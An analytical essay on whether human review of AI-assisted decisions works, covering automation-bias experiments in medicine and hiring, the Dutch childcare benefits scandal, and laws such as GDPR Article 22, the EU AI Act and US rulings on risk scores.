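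Checking sometimes takes less time than deciding. A clerk can run a pension calculation through a second program in seconds. A doctor can look straight at the spot on an X-ray where a program has marked a fracture, though she still has to search the rest of the image for any it missed. Vos's argument applies best where the only way to check an answer is to work it out again, as with a disputed account of what happened in a family. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people also defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to verify. The check is therefore likely to be weakest in the complicated cases where Vos most wants a human to decide.

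But "inevitably" is too strong. Governments limit the hours of pilots and lorry drivers even though this costs airlines and hauliers money, and they could limit an official's caseload in the same way. At 40 minutes a claim, she could handle 12 a day, so the office would need 17 officials for its 200 claims. The office would then save nothing on staff by using the machine, and would have to justify buying it by the accuracy of its decisions.

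### Following a wrong answer

Even an official with enough time to review a case can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. The official can make an error of omission, overlooking a false claim because the program raised no alert, or an error of commission, refusing a valid claim because the program recommended refusal.

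*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably not stay in use for long, so hospitals can expect fewer such mistakes. The radiologists might also have been more careful if the first ten suggestions had included a mistake.

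Pathologists did better in an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were cancerous, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In only 67 of 560 assessments did they follow the AI's estimate across an important threshold (25%). The change corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all the assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the figure isn't comparable with the radiologists' results. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, though it seemed to make them larger, so a few more minutes per file may not be enough to prevent them.

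Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an AI system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions unaided. After seeing CORA's answer to a question and saying whether its sources supported it, they could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

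Physicians were less likely to resist bad advice when they thought a source supported it. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA had the wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's, but in only eight of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions on which a wrong answer seemed well supported may have been harder. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that links to the evidence will keep a reader critical.

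Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that compared trained physicians who received some wrong recommendations with others whose recommendations had no errors. The first group was 14 percentage points less accurate, according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a university announcement of a talk about this and related studies. The announcement also reports that a course on using AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points in an earlier trial, so training can be valuable without making people good at spotting mistakes that AI states confidently.

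### Do overseers stop discrimination?

Many employers keep a person involved in AI-assisted decisions partly to catch the program's biases. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three people to interview. The researchers had matched the CVs for quality and used names and student societies to indicate race. They assigned each participant four rounds: one without recommendations, one with a neutral simulated AI, and two with a simulated AI that favoured one group, moderately in one round and severely in the other.

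People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias matched common stereotypes or reversed them. Even people who had a low opinion of the recommendations sometimes followed them.

The participants had little reason to resist the AI, because the candidates were equally good. But real discrimination often looks the same to the person approving it. Each choice of a well-qualified white candidate is defensible, and the bias shows only when someone counts the choices. Even a conscientious manager would find it hard to notice while approving one shortlist at a time.

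The European Commission's research centre ran a more direct test, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. It recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or a loan each time. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if they picked well.

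About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. The generic AI turned this into a preference for men, while the fair AI removed the gender preference but not the bias by nationality.

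Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Because the professionals followed the generic AI so loosely, they probably diluted its preference for men, which has some value. But they showed no sign of recognising which recommendations to reject, and an employer needs an overseer who can do that. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

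### Two heads are often worse than the better one

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone, even though each might be expected to catch some of the other's mistakes. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The paper used experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and both together. MIT Sloan, where Malone works, gives the total as 370 results from 106 experiments. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision, and the results were better for creating content such as text.

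The combinations still usually did better than people working alone. Adding AI tended to help people who were better than the AI, while adding a person to a better AI tended to lower its accuracy. Chanda's physicians fit this pattern. The paper's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians did much better with CORA than without it but would have done better still by copying its answer every time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial published this year with a similar result. Physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion first or second, but they didn't reliably beat the AI alone.

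An average over so many kinds of task is a poor guide to any particular office. Most of these experiments used older systems and questions with known answers, and the participants often had only the information the machine had. A social worker who has visited a family knows things that aren't in the file a program reads. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how people learn while working with AI. An overseer who never finds out which of her corrections were right has little chance of improving.

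When a decision has a checkable answer and the machine is clearly better at finding it, these results make it hard to defend a human check on grounds of accuracy. Tasioulas and Susienka could still defend the check on the grounds that someone should answer for the decision, but a person who signs without reading hardly meets that requirement.

### False security

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) studied 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise that a person must have discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms well.

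In the evidence he collected, police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but mostly to jail people the program would have released, and they tended to be harsher on black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Overseers can therefore do harm by trusting a program too much or by overriding it in the wrong cases.

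Green's second criticism is political. A promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a program it shouldn't use at all, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it. He would require the agency to justify the program in writing, with evidence that its staff can oversee it, and to use it only if it is approved after public review.

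Green acknowledges one clear exception to his conclusion that people can't reliably oversee a program. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate see a risk score. A technical fault once produced wrong scores, and the staff overrode many of them. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could tell when a score didn't fit. This suggests that people can oversee a program reasonably well when they have good information of their own, and that Green's conclusion may be too general.

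### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who pay for registered childcare can claim a benefit, which the tax authority used to pay in advance and check later. In 2013 it began using a program that learned from earlier cases to pick out applications at high risk of error or fraud. Over the following years, the authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment, and some of them lost their homes.

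The program counted lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk, so it was more likely to flag foreign parents. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official had to review each high-risk application by hand, but had no information about why the program had flagged it. The official therefore began with a suspicion they could not test or easily dismiss.

Officials demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. They labelled many parents fraudulent or grossly negligent, which stopped those parents from repaying in instalments. A special anti-fraud team investigated all the customers of certain childcare agencies together, on the assumption that most were cheating. Many victims came under suspicion this way rather than through the program.

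Other people could have stopped it. In March 2017 one of the authority's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had acted wrongly in one of the group investigations and should compensate the parents, but her superiors didn't follow her advice. Parents appealed, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the rule that they could lose the entire benefit over a small failing. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

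A better program would have prevented only part of this. If it had ignored citizenship, it would have sent fewer foreign parents to the reviewing official, but those it did send would still have faced the same ruinous demands. If the authority had asked parents to repay only what they owed, a false suspicion would have been unpleasant but not devastating. The Dutch did have human checks, but the reviewer lacked information, the legal adviser lacked authority, and the appeal court judges, who had both, for years read the law as strictly as the officials did.

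### Control and blame

"Meaningful human control" is meant to exclude a check like that reviewer's. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on autonomous weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and note that it still has no agreed definition. In the best-known philosophical account, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises as tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to people's reasons. Tracing requires that someone can follow the behaviour back to a person who understood the system and could influence it.

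The official with 200 files may fail both conditions. Suppose the program stops a woman's benefit because she missed an appointment, although she was in hospital and the rules excuse that. If the program doesn't take the hospital's letter into account and the official misses it too, a reason that should have changed the decision has no effect on it. The official signed the decision, but didn't understand how the program worked and had no realistic chance to correct it. A program that calculates pensions could meet both conditions without anyone approving individual cases, provided it applies the rates parliament has set and a named team understands it and can change it. Human approval of each case is therefore not enough for meaningful control, and not always necessary for it.

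A person can get the blame even when they had too little control over what happened. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. This is the opposite of a responsibility gap, because somebody is held responsible.

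The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a partial example. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes how a test car that had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg, which is too late for anyone to take over. Prosecutors decided that Uber, which was testing the car, was not criminally liable, but they charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. American safety investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had watched the road. But Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly, and it had recently stopped sending a second employee in each car. The investigators also criticised the company for doing too little to keep its operators attentive.

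An official who signs 200 decisions a day is in a similar position. If one turns out to be wrong, her manager can say she was free to reject it. To find out whether she was, an inquiry could ask what would have happened if she had spent 40 minutes on that file and left 16 others undone.

### What each kind of check preserves

Offices can involve a person in at least five ways, and these protect different things.

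| Design | What it preserves | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | A second, independent opinion | Time to decide the whole case | It costs as much as working without the machine |
| Approving each case | A chance to stop a decision before it does harm | Time to read the file, and information beyond the machine's answer | The person signs without reading |
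| Reviewing a sample | Knowledge of how often the machine is wrong, and where | Random selection and the power to suspend the machine | Most of the wrong decisions stand |
| Appeal to a person | A remedy for someone who objects | Clear notice, help with objecting, and a reviewer free to change the result | Those who most need it don't appeal |
| A person who explains and answers for the result | Someone to question and hold to account | Knowledge of the real grounds and the power to reopen the case | The person takes the blame for a decision she couldn't change |

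An official's agreement with the machine is much more informative if she judges the claim before seeing the machine's answer. Suppose she is right about 80% of yes-or-no claims, the machine is right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree on 148 of 200 claims and both be wrong on four of those, so a senior colleague could concentrate on the 52 disagreements. In practice, their mistakes would overlap more than this because some files are hard for everyone.

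It leaves a record of each change of mind, which an office can use to find out whether the changes help. People can still be swayed by bad advice, since Chanda's physicians and the pathologists had all committed to answers before they abandoned correct ones. Doing this for all 200 claims would take nearly 17 days of work, but an office could do it for a few claims, or for the few decisions that matter most, such as removing a child.

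Approving each case is the only one of the five that gives everyone a check before the decision takes effect without deciding the whole case again. The check depends heavily on the information the reviewer has. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, gives the example of a program that scores recorded job interviews. Poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A recruiter who knows this can listen to the recording of a low-scoring applicant with a bad microphone, but one who sees only "43% fit" has nothing to check. The program's own explanations are a weaker substitute for this information. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't prevent it.

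With the same eight hours a day, the official could instead read 12 randomly chosen files in full. After 20 working days she would have read 240 of the 4,000. If the machine is wrong about 5% of claims, she would have found about 12 of the 200 mistakes, and the other 188 claimants would still have the wrong decision. The sample mainly protects future claimants, if somebody uses it to correct the program. It is also better than case-by-case approval at revealing patterns. A count of refusals by nationality would cover all 4,000 claims and take very little time, but someone would have to read the files to find out whether a difference was justified.

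Appeals focus human effort on people who think something has gone wrong. Green objects that they put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to appeal. In the Dutch case, the appeal judges were independent of the tax authority, but this helped parents little while the judges accepted the rule that was harming them. For appeals to work, judges must therefore be willing to question the rule itself as well as how it was applied.

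Vos gives a good reason for having a person explain the result. He told his Sydney audience that machines reach conclusions in seconds, but people may need days or months to understand and accept them, so they will still need other people to explain decisions to them. For routine cases, this may take the least staff time of the five, because officials will only have to see those who want an explanation. It partly provides what Tasioulas means by answerability, but only if the official can reopen the case when a claimant's question exposes a mistake, rather than having to defend a decision she didn't make and can't change.

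### Free to disagree

All five designs also require that the person can disagree without being penalised. Formal authority isn't enough. American judges can already override risk scores, and Palmen was free to write her memo. An official who rejects the machine's answer usually has to explain why, and will look foolish if the answer turns out to be right. If she accepts a wrong answer, she can say that she followed the system. A manager who praises staff for clearing 200 files a day adds to the pressure to agree, even without forbidding anyone to disagree. There is little direct evidence on how much such penalties matter, though the professionals in Gaudeul's interviews said they put their employer's interests first.

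Managers can at least test whether a check works. Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags to see whether screeners notice them. A benefits office could add a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the day's 200, stop them from taking effect, and count how many the official rejects. If she catches only one in ten, her review gives people little protection against wrong decisions. The office should then reduce her caseload or admit that the machine is deciding, and shouldn't discipline her for failing at an impossible task. Telling her which ones she missed would also give her feedback that overseers rarely get.

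Testing overseers with deliberately wrong recommendations works only if someone knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that where people disagree about what is fair, it is hard to show that a machine has unduly influenced an overseer. If experienced judges would disagree about whether to remove a child from home, researchers cannot plant a "wrong" recommendation. But they could give judges the same fictional file with a randomly chosen recommendation, either to remove the child or to leave her at home. If most judges followed whichever recommendation they saw, researchers could conclude that the machine was in effect making the decision, without knowing which answer was right.

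## What does the law now reserve for people?

Many laws that protect human decisions apply only when a machine decides alone, so courts need a legal test for whether a person or a machine made a decision. Some laws protect the outcome, for example by forbidding the use of a program that discriminates. Others protect the process by giving people the right to reasons or an appeal, and a few require a person to be present and perform the act.

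### From France to Article 22

France's data protection law of January 1978 restricted the use of automated profiles, which are computer-made descriptions of someone's character or habits, in decisions that involved assessing a person's behaviour. A public office or company could not use a profile as the only basis for such a decision, and a court could not use one as a basis at all. On this wording, a bank manager could obey the law by considering one other fact besides the profile, but a judge who relied even partly on a profile would break it. French law still has a version of the rule for courts.

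The EU took up the weaker rule, first in a 1995 directive and then in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Stopping someone's benefit has a legal effect. Refusing an online loan application may not change the applicant's legal position, but the GDPR's preamble lists it, along with online recruitment that involves no human, as an example of a similarly significant effect.

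Article 22 has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 22 therefore often allows a machine to decide, as long as the person can appeal. It is stricter about decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about someone's health or ethnicity.

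The word "solely" could have made Article 22 easy to avoid, since an official's signature might make a machine's decision count as a human one. European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines finalised in 2018. They said that a company can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Two years later, Huq still thought that no jurisdiction had precisely defined the right to a human decision.

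### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union examined the problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. When OQ asked how it had worked out the score, SCHUFA gave only an outline, saying that the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision.

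If the court had accepted this, OQ would have had very little protection. The lender might have claimed that its staff made the decision, and it couldn't have explained a score that another company had calculated. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern about "a risk of circumventing" Article 22. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

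Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, points out that the ruling depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. This makes the test much harder to satisfy just by having a person sign the letters, because a court can look at what happened to the applicants.

But how often people follow a score doesn't reliably show who is deciding. Suppose two lenders each refuse 970 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants. Staff at the first read every application and usually agree with the score, while staff at the second never open one. A third lender accepts a fifth of its low-scoring applicants at random, so it follows the score less often than the other two, even though nobody there judges the applicants. To tell the three apart, a court would also need to know what the staff read and how long they spent on it. The ruling also concerned a score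 from an outside company. If a benefits office runs its own program, the main question is whether its officials really take part in the decision.

### Britain changes the rule and the EU debates it

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A landlord may now let a program reject a tenant because of her income, without her consent. He must tell her about the decision and let her respond to it, contest it and have a person intervene. If the program used her health records, the old kind of ban would still apply unless she gave explicit consent, or the landlord had a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest.

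The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Signing a decision without considering it doesn't qualify, but the Act doesn't define what does. It only requires consideration of how far the decision relied on profiling. A minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. The government could therefore declare that an official who approves 200 benefit decisions a day is meaningfully involved in each of them.

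The police normally have to provide the same safeguards. They can withhold all of them where necessary, for example to protect an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The test for the intelligence services is much looser. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have stepped in but never looked at the case.

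The EU has not amended Article 22, although the European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal no longer framed the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities also wanted to keep the prohibition, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, largely agreed with the authorities. Its explanatory note of April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, restored the prohibition, and its May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) kept the right to human intervention.

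The April note included one concession to business, which would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. An online lender could then rely on the contract exception while employing loan officers who could do the work. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. But talks can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

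### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 22 gives rights to the person affected, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for how companies build their systems. It requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, asylum and the work of courts. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with suitable training and authority.

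For most systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve individual decisions. The main exception is identifying people from a distance, for example by their faces, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 mostly ensures that someone can intervene, but a trained official with a well-designed override button could still never use it.

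Vos noticed that the Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems that "assist" judges in researching and applying the law, but doesn't mention systems that give judgment themselves. He thought it would be surprising if the list didn't cover these too. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but shouldn't replace them, and that the final decision must remain human. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a separate ban.

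Article 14 is not yet enforceable, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules before they took effect. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the Council approved changes to the Act in June. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, benefits and courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, people in the EU who want a human decision will mostly have to rely on Article 22.

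### A risk score and a prison sentence

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its best-known ruling concerns COMPAS, the commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after police linked the car to a shooting. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge cited this rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because COMPAS's maker kept its method secret and partly because the score described a group rather than him as an individual.

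In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and held that a judge may consider a risk score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must warn the judge about the score's weaknesses, including that it identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals.

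The ruling protects the process, but its main requirement is easy to meet. Loomis's judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, but people are bad at knowing what influenced them. A judge who has seen a high score can usually find something else in the file to justify a long sentence.

### Therapy, medical cover and work

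Some newer laws reserve a particular act for people. In August 2025 Illinois passed a law that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for scheduling and notes, but it may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or try to detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar ban the same year.

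The Illinois law requires a person to be present in a therapy conversation. A signature can't replace that presence, though it might be enough for a treatment plan. The ban applies however well a program performs, so it works like an objection in principle. But officials defended it largely as a way to protect patients from unqualified products, which is an objection about performance. The law also exempts peer support and religious counselling, and it may not cover a company that sells a "companion" instead of a therapist. It doesn't stop a teenager from confiding in an ordinary chatbot.

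Since January 2025, California law has allowed only a doctor or another qualified professional to refuse, delay or reduce medical cover on the ground that treatment is not medically necessary. Insurers may use AI to help judge necessity, but the AI must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups.

Other states define the human role differently. Texas forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make any part of a decision to refuse treatment. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such refusal personally and use independent medical judgement. These laws mainly restrict refusals, so an insurer can often let a machine approve treatment without human review. This makes sense if a wrongful refusal does more harm than an unnecessary scan, but a machine that approves too readily can expose patients to treatment they don't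 need.

Illinois regulates the outcome of employment decisions made with AI, but doesn't require a person to make them. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating, for example by race or sex, and must tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. An employer could therefore let a fair program choose whom to hire, but having a recruiter sign every rejection would not make a biased program legal.

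The EU has gone further for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Under its 2024 directive on platform work, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. Platforms may still let a program offer someone work, which reflects the same concern about refusals as the American insurance laws.

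### The use of force

No treaty requires a person to approve each attack. The laws of war require whoever plans an attack to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm to civilians, but they don't specify how much of this work a machine may do. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft them. The governments did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

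Much will depend on what the experts mean by human control. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not necessarily mean that a person must approve each target. For example, a commander might send a drone to destroy any enemy radar it finds in a valley over the next two hours. She would have judged the place, time and kind of target without seeing the radar or the family that may have stopped beside it. A rule that required her to confirm the target would be much stricter than one that required only her order.

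The clearest agreement is on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This was a political statement, so no court can enforce it.

### Can a machine be a tribunal?

European courts must also follow Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the United Kingdom as well as EU countries. Article 6 guarantees people a fair and public hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law" when a court decides their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. In Durham, Vos asked whether a machine could be such a tribunal. If it could, people might need new rights against machine judges. If it couldn't, he thought courts might breach Article 6 every time machine learning informed a decision. The second concern seems exaggerated, because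 a judge who reads a machine's summary is still the tribunal, just as when she reads a clerk's note.

Vos concluded that a machine probably isn't an independent and impartial tribunal, though he could see both sides. He argued that a machine's training always dictates its response, so it can only mimic independence. He admitted that upbringing and education also shape human judges, and then relied on a different argument, that machines can't feel empathy or show mercy. But Article 6 mentions neither empathy nor mercy, and a judge who feels nothing for a defendant can still be impartial.

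The case law of the European Court of Human Rights gives Vos better arguments. When the court assesses a tribunal's independence, it considers how members are appointed, how long they serve and what protects them from outside pressure. A ministry or supplier that could retrain a machine judge overnight would have more power over that judge than any government should have over a court. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the court also said that a tribunal must consist of judges with technical competence and "moral integrity". The case did not concern machines, but it would be hard to show that a program had moral integrity.

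A right of appeal to a human judge would sometimes solve the problem. The European Court of Human Rights lets an administrative body that isn't an independent tribunal decide first, if a proper court can then fully reconsider the case. But it held in *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984) that ordinary criminal courts must meet the standard themselves. A machine could therefore probably impose a parking penalty subject to a full appeal, but it could not try a burglary case on those terms unless it counted as a tribunal. In civil disputes, people can already give up a court hearing by agreeing to arbitration, so the Convention leaves most room for machine judges where both sides consent. Vos said in Edinburgh that a change in the law should come first, after careful debate.

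### China, Brazil and elsewhere

In the same Edinburgh lecture, Vos said that judges in China, Brazil and Argentina already use AI extensively to inform their decisions. But in 2022 China's Supreme People's Court said that AI must not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. Its output is only for reference, and the judge remains responsible for the decision. As written, this rule is stricter than Vos's position, because it makes no exception for consent. However, some Chinese courts use software that warns when a judgment departs from similar cases, and a judge who expects her superiors to see the warning has less freedom than the rule suggests.

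Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the country's courts, made a similar rule in 2025. Judges may use AI to help draft decisions, but they must check the result and take full responsibility for it. Outside the courts, Brazilians have a weaker right under the country's data protection law, which lets them ask for a review of a decision made solely by automated means. Congress wanted a person to carry out the review, but the president vetoed that requirement in 2019. If a bank's program refuses a loan, the bank could apparently use a second program to review the refusal, without involving a person.

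Canada's federal directive on automated decisions is one of the clearest official rules tying the human role to the stakes. It sorts systems into four levels by how serious and lasting their effects are likely to be. At the lowest two levels, where harm is usually brief or reversible, a system may decide without direct human involvement, but at the highest two a person must make the final decision.

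*The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the governments and political bodies that have endorsed such a right. Together these endorsements cover most of the world's population. However, many appear in ethics guidelines, which people usually can't enforce. The American *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), for example, said that people should be able to choose a human alternative where appropriate, but it created no legal right.

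The paper distinguishes three forms of the right. The first lets people contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, as in Britain. The second lets them opt out and have a human decide instead. China's data protection law, for example, lets people refuse decisions made only by automated means if the effects on them are major. The third bars machines from making certain decisions at all, as the EU's directive does for closing a courier's account on a platform. According to the paper, the line between a human decision and an AI one is often unclear, and will become less clear as people and machines decide together.

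This wide support has led some scholars to see the beginnings of an international human right. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* discusses this view but notes that the idea of digital rights becoming human rights is controversial. *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (Farooqui, 2026) argues for a narrower right to a human judge as part of a fair trial. This right is easier to define and has more support in existing rules, since China, Brazil and England all say that judges must remain responsible for judgments.

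### When a signature is enough

The rules differ in how easily a person who does almost nothing could satisfy them.

| Rule | What it mainly protects | Would a formal signature satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| French rule for courts | Process | No, because a profile can't be a basis for the judgment |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Process | No, if the person had no real influence |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Process | No, except that the intelligence services need only an opportunity to intervene |
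| AI Act, Article 14 | Process | Usually irrelevant, since the duty is to make oversight possible |
| *State v. Loomis* | Process | No, but adding independent reasons may be enough |
| Illinois therapy law | Presence | No for a conversation, and possibly for a treatment plan |
| California medical cover law | Presence and process | No on its wording, but a hasty approval is hard to detect |
| Illinois employment law | Outcome | No, because discrimination is unlawful whoever signs |
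| EU platform work directive | Presence | No on its wording, since a human must take the decision |
| Canadian directive, top two levels | Presence | Unclear, since it doesn't say how closely the person must look |
| Chinese and Brazilian court rules | Presence | No on their wording, but they depend on judges checking the output |

Hardly any of these rules openly allows a person to sign a decision without reviewing the case, so the practical question is whether anyone can prove that the review didn't happen. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after a program had flagged them. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor had signed every refusal, and a patient who saw only her own letter couldn't have known how little time the doctor had spent.

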